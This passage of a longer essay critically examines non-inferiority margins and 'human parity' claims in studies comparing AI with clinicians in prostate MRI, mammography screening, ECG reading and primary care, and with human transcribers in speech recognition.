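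For this comparison, the abstract reports that non-inferiority "was not confirmed" because the AI's specificity was lower. But it gives the lower end of the interval as −0.04, inside the margin of −0.05, with p < 0.001. By the usual rule, that establishes non-inferiority, and a shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point is no reason to fail. Either one of the figures is wrong or the researchers applied a further criterion that the abstract omits. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeated the negative result, while the team's announcement, *Primary Outcomes Published in The Lancet Oncology* (2024), called the AI "comparable to the standard of care" and did not mention the failed test.

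Neither comparison is entirely fair. The panel lacked information that radiologists normally have, which favors the AI. The routine readings helped to decide who had a biopsy, which favors the radiologists, because a cancer on a scan they had called clear counted against them only if another biopsy or later follow-up revealed it. A hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists should still give more weight to the comparison with routine practice, since that is what the AI would replace.

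The same design has since produced a similar result for pancreatic cancer. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care* (2025), 68 radiologists read CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had the disease. The AI's AUROC was 0.92, against 0.88 for the radiologists, so it was non-inferior at a margin of 0.05 and also superior. This establishes an advantage over a panel reading scans from a group in which more than a third of patients had pancreatic cancer. The PI-CAI results are a reason to expect a smaller advantage over routine practice.

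### What the physicians were allowed to use

Microsoft's tests of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, show how much working conditions can matter. The system and the physicians work through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. The hardest cases come from published records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In King and Nori (2025), *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft announced that the system solved up to 85% of them, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the test had 304 cases, and 21 American and British generalists solved 19.9% of them. The physicians could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

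Microsoft published a new version of the comparison in *Science* in October 2026, this time with physicians who could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that these physicians scored 36% on the hard cases and the system scored 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and the system scored 80%.

The AI scored far higher both times, so the conclusion that it beats generalists on these cases is secure, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the hard cases the lead fell from about 65 points to 47, almost entirely because the physicians' score rose by 16 points. Reference materials may not explain the whole rise, since the physicians and the selection of cases could also have differed. But a 16-point change in the human score is larger than any margin researchers would normally set. A weaker system that solved 30%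 of the cases would have beaten the 2025 physicians by 10 points and lost to the 2026 physicians by 6.

Even the second comparison leaves out specialists, who would normally handle such illnesses after a generalist's referral. The evidence supports "better than generalists with reference materials" but not "better than doctors". The test also used simulated patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

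### Ten points, five points and extra recalls

The choice of margin can also determine whether software is judged non-inferior. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* compared software with the original radiologists' readings for 252 patients at six UK sites. The AUROC was 0.91 for the software and 0.95 for the radiologists, which met the study's non-inferiority margin of 10%. With a margin of 0.05, as in PI-CAI, a study of this size with an observed gap of 0.04 would almost certainly have failed. These AUROCs mean that the software ranks a healthy man above a man with cancer 9% of the time, compared with 5% for the radiologists. Some of the gap may come from the reference standard, which counted men without a biopsy as healthy if the radiologists had judged their MRI clear.

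Other studies set no margin. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared software with routine readings of 959 patients and described the two AUROCs, 0.763 and 0.739, as "comparable" because the difference had a p-value of 0.28. At the usual threshold for a biopsy, however, the radiologists detected 96.0% of the 830 significant cancers and the software 91.3%, so the radiologists missed about 33 and the software about 72. The software raised fewer false alarms, but the AUROCs don't show this difference in trade-offs. Overall accuracy was even less informative, because 86.5% of these patients had significant cancer, and calling every scan positive would have been more accurate than the radiologists (85.9%) or the software (84.0%).

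Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023) discuss the choice between margins of 5 and 10 points in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool to detect breast cancer*. In the UK's screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and a further review settles disagreements. Cushnan and colleagues tested whether an AI tool could replace one of the two readers, using scans from 26,000 women, 526 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months. They kept the tool's name and results confidential but published the lessons for future tests.

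They described 10 points as the traditional margin for such studies but rejected it because a loss that large would matter clinically. They chose 5 points and wrote that even this was "potentially still too large". They calculated that 470 cancers would give 90% power at a margin of 10 points and 80% at 5. Those figures can't rest on the same assumptions, because a study with 80% power at 5 points would have more than 99% at 10.

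A 5-point margin for sensitivity allows the tool to miss about 26 more of the 526 cancers, while the same margin for specificity allows it to recall about 1,270 more healthy women for further tests. First readers in a later UK study recalled 5.5% of women, which would be about 1,430 of the 26,000, so the margin would allow recalls almost to double. The radiologists advising Cushnan's team thought the screening programme couldn't cope with any increase in recalls, so the team set one of the tool's thresholds to match the specificity of human second readers. A much narrower margin for specificity would have fitted that advice better.

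That later study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's system on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. It compared the AI with the person who had read each scan first, again with a 5-point margin. The AI's sensitivity was superior (54.1% against 43.7%) and its specificity was non-inferior (94.3% against 95.2%). The AI would have caught about 210 more cancers than the first readers and recalled about 1,160 more women. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a clinical judgment, and a reader told only that the AI's specificity was "non-inferior" would not know about the trade-off.

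The sensitivities are low because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that nobody had seen on the original scan. When they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, the same AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. Cushnan and colleagues point out that including too many screening-detected cancers favours human readers, who found those cancers in the first place, while including too many cancers diagnosed later favours the AI. They recommend keeping the proportions that a real screening programme would see.

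Scoring a whole scan as right or wrong can also overstate the AI's accuracy. If software flags the scan of a woman who develops cancer two years later, the flag counts as correct even if the software reacted to a harmless spot elsewhere. Cushnan's team couldn't check this because the vendor declined to provide locations. Kelly's team could, and found that the AI had marked the exact lesion in 58% of the flagged cancers that appeared between screenings.

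The AI failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in two of Kelly's subgroups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower, with an interval from −16 to 0. Among 2,192 women from the most deprived areas, it was 7 points higher, but the interval ran from −10 to +24. Both groups included few cancers, so the results are inconclusive.

The result also applies only to the threshold and patients tested. When Kelly's team ran the AI silently at two services in 2023, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Because nearly all screened women are healthy, this means the AI's specificity was about 7 points lower than the readers'. That was outside the margin the AI had met on the stored scans, so the team had to change the threshold.

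### When nobody checks the negative cases

Men with a clear prostate MRI usually have no biopsy, so researchers often can't tell whether the AI or the radiologist was right about them. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for the successor to PI-CAI, gives this as a reason for dropping non-inferiority as the main test. In the study's three patient groups, between 33% and 67% of the men had no biopsy or follow-up to check the result, and leaving them out would distort the comparison.

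The protocol tests for *interchangeability* instead, meaning whether the AI agrees with the patient's diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. That diagnosis comes from a biopsy if there was one and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists. The researchers will estimate the radiologists' rate of agreement from the 62 readers in PI-CAI, adjust it for how common cancer is in each group, and subtract a margin of 5 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% interval for the AI's rate has to be above the result.

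This bar is low because readers in PI-CAI treated many doubtful scans as positive in order to miss few cancers. They agreed with the final diagnosis on 89.5% of the men who had significant cancer but only 58.1% of those who didn't, which lowers their overall agreement where most men don't have significant cancer. The last column of the table shows how often a program that always answered "no cancer" would agree with the final diagnosis.

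| Patient group | Men | With significant cancer | Average radiologist's agreement | Bar for the AI | Always "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (men referred for diagnosis) | 476 | 30% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 70% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening) | 1,143 | 17% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 83% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening) | 391 | 4% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 96% |

A program that never found any cancer would pass in all three groups, even after allowing for the width of its interval. A system with an AUROC of 0.75 would also pass in PRIME, because it agrees with the diagnosis 70% of the time in the protocol's simulation of a population where 30% have cancer. The PI-CAI panel's AUROC was 0.86.

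The team is not proposing such a program, and its plan includes sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as secondary measures, which would reveal one. But a pass on the main test alone will be weak evidence that the AI can stand in for a radiologist. Requiring the AI to pass separately for men with and without cancer, with sensitivity and specificity as co-primary endpoints, would fix this, although the missing biopsies would make sensitivity hard to measure.

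According to the protocol, two PI-CAI radiologists reading the same scan gave the same yes-or-no answer only 73.4% of the time. With that much variation, the same AI could look much better or worse than radiologists in a study with two or three readers, depending on which readers were chosen.

### A margin the sample could not test

A study needs enough cases of each kind for its margin to be meaningful. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. They measured how well it detects STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. Doctors saw the software's output on alternate days. On the other days it ran in the background, so the researchers could compare its answers with the doctors' unaided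 ones on the same ECGs.

Although 763 patients came on those days, the paired comparison included only 118 ECGs, 60 with STEMI and 58 without. The software detected 58 of the 60 STEMI cases, and the doctors detected 41. The software correctly cleared 44 of the 58 others, and the doctors cleared 49. Choi and colleagues had set a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. They concluded that the software was non-inferior on sensitivity but not on specificity, where the interval extended to −10.7 points. Their table nevertheless marks both results as "Confirmed".

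The text is right and the table is wrong, but the published intervals don't fit the counts either. The article puts the lower end of the interval for the difference in sensitivity at −2.5 points, which would mean the software might be slightly worse than the doctors. But the software detected 58 of the 60 STEMIs and the doctors detected 41. No matter how their errors overlapped, those counts give a lower end of at least +15 points, so the software was clearly more sensitive. For specificity, the counts give a lower end of −16 points or worse.

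With 58 ECGs, three extra errors exceed a 5-point margin. Even if the software and the doctors were equally specific and disagreed as rarely as these counts allow, a study would need about 360 ECGs without STEMI for 90% power at that margin. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers but still describe the results as "comparable performance within statistical limits". The software's specificity was 8.6 points lower, and the study couldn't rule out a deficit of 16 points, so the results don't support that description.

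The reference standard also favoured the software. The experts who set the correct answers saw only the ECG tracing, which is all the software uses. The treating doctors knew the patient's symptoms, and a reading influenced by them could be marked wrong even if the patient turned out to be having a heart attack. A standard based on what cardiologists later found in the arteries would have tested the more important judgment of whether the patient was having a heart attack.

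The study makes the same mistake about deaths. In-hospital mortality was 17.0% on days when doctors saw the software's output and 16.8% on other days, which the abstract calls "comparable". A simple calculation from the counts gives an interval for the difference from about 3.5 points lower to 4 points higher on the days with the software's output. The article's discussion is more careful and states that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of no effect.

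### Why pooling studies doesn't settle the question

Reviewers often combine small or conflicting reader studies, but the results soon become outdated. The 2021 review *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* found too little evidence to recommend using the software in clinics, because most comparisons were small and came from a single hospital. Three years later, PI-CAI addressed much of that criticism.

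The review of generative AI by Takita and colleagues also covers outdated models. It found no significant overall difference in accuracy between AI and physicians, but the AI was significantly less accurate than expert physicians. The overall figure averages results for experts, trainees and everyone in between, so it depends on how many studies recruited each group, and this will remain true with newer models.

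Suppose an AI beats trainees by 15 points in five studies and trails specialists by 15 points in five others. The average difference is zero, with an interval of about ±10, so the pooled result is "no significant difference". With seven trainee studies and three specialist ones, the same AI would come out 6 points ahead, even though its difference from each group had not changed.

Pooling methods add to the problem because they usually allow the true difference to vary between studies, which widens the confidence interval when the studies disagree. Reviewers are therefore more likely to find no significant difference when the evidence is more inconsistent.

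Replacing the ordinary test with an equivalence test doesn't fix this. With 50 studies of each kind, the interval in the example shrinks to about ±3 points, and the AI passes a test of equivalence to "physicians" at a margin of 5, although it differs by 15 points from every group it was compared with. Reviewers have to apply the margin to each kind of reader separately. They can also report a *prediction interval*, the range in which the difference in a new study is likely to fall. In the example it would span at least 15 points in each direction, so the average would be a poor guide to how the AI compares with a particular hospital's staff.

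## Trials and observation in working clinics

Studies of stored cases can show how accurate an AI's judgments are, but not what happens to patients when a clinic starts using it. The missing-biopsy problem from the prostate studies also arises in breast screening, because nobody called back the women whom only the AI would have flagged. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe this limitation of earlier studies in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

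Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI software on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with *interval cancers*, breast cancers that appear between screening rounds after screening has missed them. The software detected 19% of these cancers. Lång and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate. A radiologist might have dismissed the AI's mark. To find out how many interval cancers AI prevents, researchers have to use it in current screening and then wait about two years.

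They also need a fair comparison. A randomised trial assigns patients to AI-supported care by chance, so the groups are alike on average in age, risk and everything else. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the care or from chance, and the confidence interval allows for chance.

### Analysing everyone as assigned

In every trial, some patients don't get the care they were randomly assigned. For example, the software may fail to read an image, or a doctor in the control group may get access to the AI by mistake. The usual *intention-to-treat* analysis still counts these patients in their assigned group. A *per-protocol* analysis counts only patients who got their assigned care as planned.

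Suppose the true rate of interval cancers is 1.8 per 1,000 women after double reading by two radiologists and 2.25 after AI-supported reading, which is 25% higher. AI-supported reading should then fail a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin. But if 30% of the women assigned to AI-supported reading actually get double reading, the rate in that group falls to about 2.1. When women are analyzed by the group they were assigned to, the AI group's rate is only 17.5% higher, so AI-supported reading would pass the test in a large enough trial.

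Leaving out those women can make the AI look better than it is. If staff switch to double reading whenever a mammogram looks difficult, a per-protocol analysis removes the difficult mammograms from the AI group but keeps them in the control group. Researchers who claim non-inferiority should therefore show it in both analyses. Where they can identify the affected patients in advance, such as women with breast implants, they can remove them from both groups.

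### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of mammography screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI rated the risk of cancer, and the rating determined whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not compare an AI working alone with a radiologist.

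The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% non-inferiority margin. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

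The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the control group, and a standard calculation from those counts reproduces the published confidence interval. With one more interval cancer in the AI group, the upper end of the interval would have been just under 1.20. With two more, it would have been 1.21, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

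The abstract confusingly puts p = 0.41 beside the words "non-inferior proportion ratio", but that figure fits the ordinary test of no difference. The p-value for non-inferiority at a 20% margin is about 0.02. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading leaves at most 18% more interval cancers than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

Some readers took the Lancet trial to show that AI reduced interval breast cancers, although the reduction was not statistically significant. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, reported "significant decreases in interval breast cancer rates". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Eric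 Topol cited the same figure in arguing for AI in all mammography. An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers is stronger. The position paper reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so it rises with every extra cancer detected, including any that would never have caused symptoms. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.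 Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these two kinds.

### Was a 20% margin too wide?

A 20% margin on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 allows an increase of about 0.35 per 1,000, or some 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The trial would have failed with a 15% margin, because the confidence interval reaches 18%. The last column of the table gives the number of women needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing if the two kinds of reading led to equal rates.

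| Margin | Extra interval cancers allowed in the AI group | MASAI's result | Women needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Non-inferiority not shown | 980,000 |
| 15% | 14 | Non-inferiority not shown | 460,000 |
| 20% | 19 | Non-inferiority shown | 270,000 |
| 30% | 28 | Non-inferiority shown | 130,000 |

The best argument for MASAI's 20% margin is that interval cancers are rare. Even with that margin, the trial had only about a one in four chance of showing non-inferiority if AI made no difference, and a trial with a 10% margin would need nearly two million women. Researchers could have chosen a more common outcome, such as cancers detected at screening, but interval cancers are closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. MASAI also measured the reduction in workload that might justify tolerating a small increase in interval cancers.

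A margin's percentage can also be misleading. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 stored mammograms, used a 10% margin, half of MASAI's. But 10% of the roughly 262 cancers detected in MASAI's control group would be 26, more than the 19 extra cancers between screening rounds that MASAI's margin allowed. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, since some cancers that screening misses grow slowly enough to be found at the next round instead of in between.

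The margin may be wider than the second radiologist's whole contribution, which is the relevant M1 if the question is whether AI can take over that work. If the second radiologist accounts for 7% of the cancers that double reading finds, single reading without AI would miss about 18 cancers in a group this size. That is inside the margin even if all of them surfaced before the next screening, so a large enough trial of single reading without AI could also pass. MASAI had no group with single reading and no AI, so it can't show how much of the second reader's contribution the AI replaced. The extra detections suggest that the AI more than made up for the missing reader, but they don't prove it for interval cancers.

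In a programme that screens a million women, the margin would allow about 350 more interval cancers each round, and Miranda Gómez notes that these tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. He also points out that the trial took place in one country and used one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

### One radiologist and an AI on the same mammograms

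ScreenTrustCAD, at a hospital in Stockholm, avoided needing a huge sample by having two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report on 55,581 women in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Each reader worked without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of first readers would have caught.

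| First readers | Cancers detected | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

The main comparison was between one radiologist with AI and two radiologists, with a margin of a 15% relative reduction in cancers detected. All the AI combinations passed, and all would also have passed with a 10% margin.

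The AI alone passed the 15% test because the study was paired, with the AI and the radiologists assessing the same women. The AI caught 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and they caught 23 that it missed, so they disagreed on only 42 cancers. If the totals of 246 and 250 had come from two separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 0.83 to 1.17, and the AI alone would have failed the test.

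Dembrower and colleagues based the margin on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists detected 15% fewer cancers than the most sensitive quarter. A group that included mammography radiologists and statisticians agreed on the margin. Like other margins based on variation among people, it widens as their skill varies more. It also allowed about 37 missed cancers against 250 found. The design would let the researchers calculate how many cancers one radiologist alone would have flagged, which readers need to know to judge whether 37 is too many.

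"AI alone" means that only the AI chose which mammograms went to discussion; two radiologists still decided whom to recall. Those radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks in every discussion, including those a colleague had started. So the "two radiologists" row doesn't quite describe ordinary practice, because it includes AI help at the discussion stage. In a later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women had cancer more often when the AI had flagged them than when a radiologist had.

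For 124 mammograms with no second reading by a radiologist, the researchers used the AI's answer instead. That makes the two sides identical on those cases and so look more alike overall, though 124 mammograms would contain less than one cancer on average.

Dembrower and colleagues couldn't measure interval cancers for each method because their study was paired, so every woman had all three readings and one course of care. The outcome was cancer diagnosed within three months. Only women flagged by at least one reading had further tests, so the researchers could compare how many cancers each combination of readings found but couldn't calculate its sensitivity or specificity.

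### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM is a much larger German study without randomisation. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The radiologists decided case by case whether to use a viewer that showed the AI's output. The viewer labelled some mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists who were about to clear one that the AI rated highly suspicious. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer.

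The radiologists did not choose at random when to use the AI. The AI rated 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, against 53.3% in the control group, and some pairs of readers used the software more than others. Eisemann and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each mammogram would end up in the AI group, given its readers and the AI's rating. They then gave most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group, and this correction changed the results a good deal.

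| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for tests | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the comparison group. After adjustment, it had 2.5% fewer (interval from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more), and Eisemann and colleagues declared it non-inferior on recalls. Adjustment also raised the gain in cancers detected from 8% to 17.6% (interval from 5.7% to 30.8%).

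With numbers this large, the choice of margin hardly matters. The conclusion depends on whether the adjustment captured the radiologists' reasons for using the viewer. The researchers checked this by running the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, where the true effect should be zero. They got 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%, and took this as "indicating no residual confounding". This is the same mistake as reading a non-significant difference as parity, because the interval is wide enough to include a bias of more than 10%, which could account for over half of the observed gain.

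The result is still a useful record of ordinary practice. The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms that radiologists in the AI group were about to clear. They accepted it in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. These figures don't measure how an AI performs without radiologists. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated removing human readers for mammograms rated normal, detection rose by 16.7%, but the simulation depends on the same adjustment.

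### The British trial of AI as second reader

EDITH, which the University of Warwick is running with Cambridge University Hospitals, is a randomised trial with a planned 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives the recruitment period as May 2026 to November 2028. The trial randomises whole clinic days to one of three arms. One arm uses standard double reading, another replaces the second reader with an AI, and in the third an AI first rates each mammogram to determine whether one or two experts read it. People make the final decision on every recall.

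One of the trial's two main outcomes is the recall rate, which is tested for non-inferiority with a margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. The team set this margin after consulting patient and public representatives. With about 220,000 women in each arm, it allows about 440 extra recalls, an increase of about 5% on the German rate of 38 per 1,000. Kelly and colleagues used a 5-point specificity margin, which allows about 50 extra flags per 1,000 healthy women, but it applied to a single reader's opinion before any discussion.

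For cancer detection, EDITH aims to show superiority and treats a gain of 1 per 1,000 as clinically meaningful. The null hypothesis in the registry is a difference smaller than that, which would make the test far harder to pass than an ordinary superiority test. If EDITH found exactly the same gain as MASAI, 1.4 per 1,000, its confidence interval would extend at least 0.4 in each direction, to just below 1, and the trial would fail the test. The team more likely means that 1 per 1,000 is the smallest gain it wants to be able to detect.

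Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before they have had time to appear. This is a limitation because few of MASAI's extra detections corresponded to avoided interval cancers.

EDITH's ISRCTN entry also covers mammograms that the AI can't read, such as those of some women with implants. Two human readers will read these, but the women will still count in the AI arm. This makes the arms slightly more alike, so the recall test is easier to pass. If 5% of mammograms were unreadable, a true increase of 2.1 recalls per 1,000 among the rest would appear as 2.0 across the whole arm. The team's reason is sound, since a screening service that adopted the AI would have the same unreadable mammograms and the same fallback. A high failure rate would hide more of the increase, however, and EDITH will report the rate.

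### AI advice and patients' recovery in Nairobi

Mammography trials can count cancers, but in general medicine the outcome that matters is whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial that measured this at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of Kenya's primary care. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded. It read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

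The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%.

Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were instead lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Agweyu and colleagues put the absolute effect at between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. The raw counts, without that adjustment, give a range of about 4 fewer to 7 more.

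The adjusted figures are probably the better guide, because the trial randomized only 103 officers, which left the clinics unbalanced. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, and another had 90 and 585. But the reassuring upper limit of 1 extra failure per 1,000 depends on the adjustment.

If the adjustment is right, the trial excludes all but a tiny increase in treatment failures. The AI-supported officers would be non-inferior at a margin of, say, 5 failures per 1,000, but nobody set a margin beforehand. The trial doesn't exclude a substantial benefit. The range of 13 fewer to 1 more failures per 1,000 includes the fall of 10 that the researchers had hoped for, although the odds ratio's interval narrowly rules it out. The data therefore support saying that the trial didn't show a reduction, but not the abstract's stronger statement that the AI "did not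 reduce treatment failure".

Several things made the two groups more alike. Officers in the same clinic could talk to each other, and a software error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The trial tested the effect of offering AI advice, which is what a clinic would be buying, and it can't show how patients would have done if officers had followed the advice more often.

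The intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses gave the same odds ratio and interval. This is not very reassuring, because the analyses differ by only 33 patients, all in the control group, and could hardly have given different results. The researchers had already excluded more than 1,100 consultations for reasons such as mixed groups, officers who hadn't consented or several officers seeing one patient.

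The AI improved officers' notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a panel would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The AI would have looked like a clear success in an evaluation based only on stored notes. But many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer writes, so better notes may change few outcomes within two weeks.

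The trial's evidence is weakest on safety. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) and the paper's abstract both state that the tool "was safe". Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference is not "evidence of safety equivalence", and they cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

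## Claims of human parity in speech recognition and translation, re-tested

Comparisons on stored recordings or texts are much cheaper to repeat than a trial like the one in Nairobi, especially if the researchers publish their data. Microsoft researchers announced "human parity" in transcribing telephone conversations in 2016 and in translating Chinese news into English in 2018. Other teams then re-ran both comparisons with different people, texts or sample sizes, and often reached a different conclusion. The systems are long out of date, but few other parity claims have been re-tested as thoroughly.

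### Which transcribers count as human performance

Transcription is usually scored by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured it on two standard sets of English telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

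Researchers had often cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace it only to a "personal communication". They measured the rate themselves by slipping the recordings into a commercial transcription firm's weekly work for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. IBM researchers thought the resulting error rate for Switchboard looked high. In their own study, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), a transcription company picked three people with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. A senior transcriber then checked their work.

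| Transcriber or system | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm in Microsoft's test | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the commercial firm on both Switchboard and CallHome, but more than each of IBM's three transcribers. On CallHome, its error rate was 4.2 points higher than that of the best IBM transcriber, or about 900 extra errors in 21,600 words. Using different transcribers changed the human error rate on CallHome by up to 4.5 points, 15 times the system's original lead. Fixing a margin in advance wouldn't have settled the dispute, because no sensible margin is wide enough to cover both groups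 of transcribers. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

IBM's human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% favour people somewhat, because Saon and colleagues chose the best transcriber by their score on the test itself. The three transcribers averaged about 5.3% and 7.4%, and the error rates of Microsoft's system were still higher than these averages by 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

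Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two of the Microsoft researchers, defend their benchmark in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They explain that they wanted to measure ordinary high-volume professional work, not the best that people can do. IBM's team listened to the audio 12 to 18 times in all, and its transcribers could apparently hear whole conversations, while the commercial firm heard the same short segments as the system. A larger team that discussed its disagreements would do better still, so Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort".

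This is a good defence of the claim that the system made no more errors than a commercial transcription service, but the paper's title claimed more. The firm's transcribers also seem to have been working fast. They left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times.

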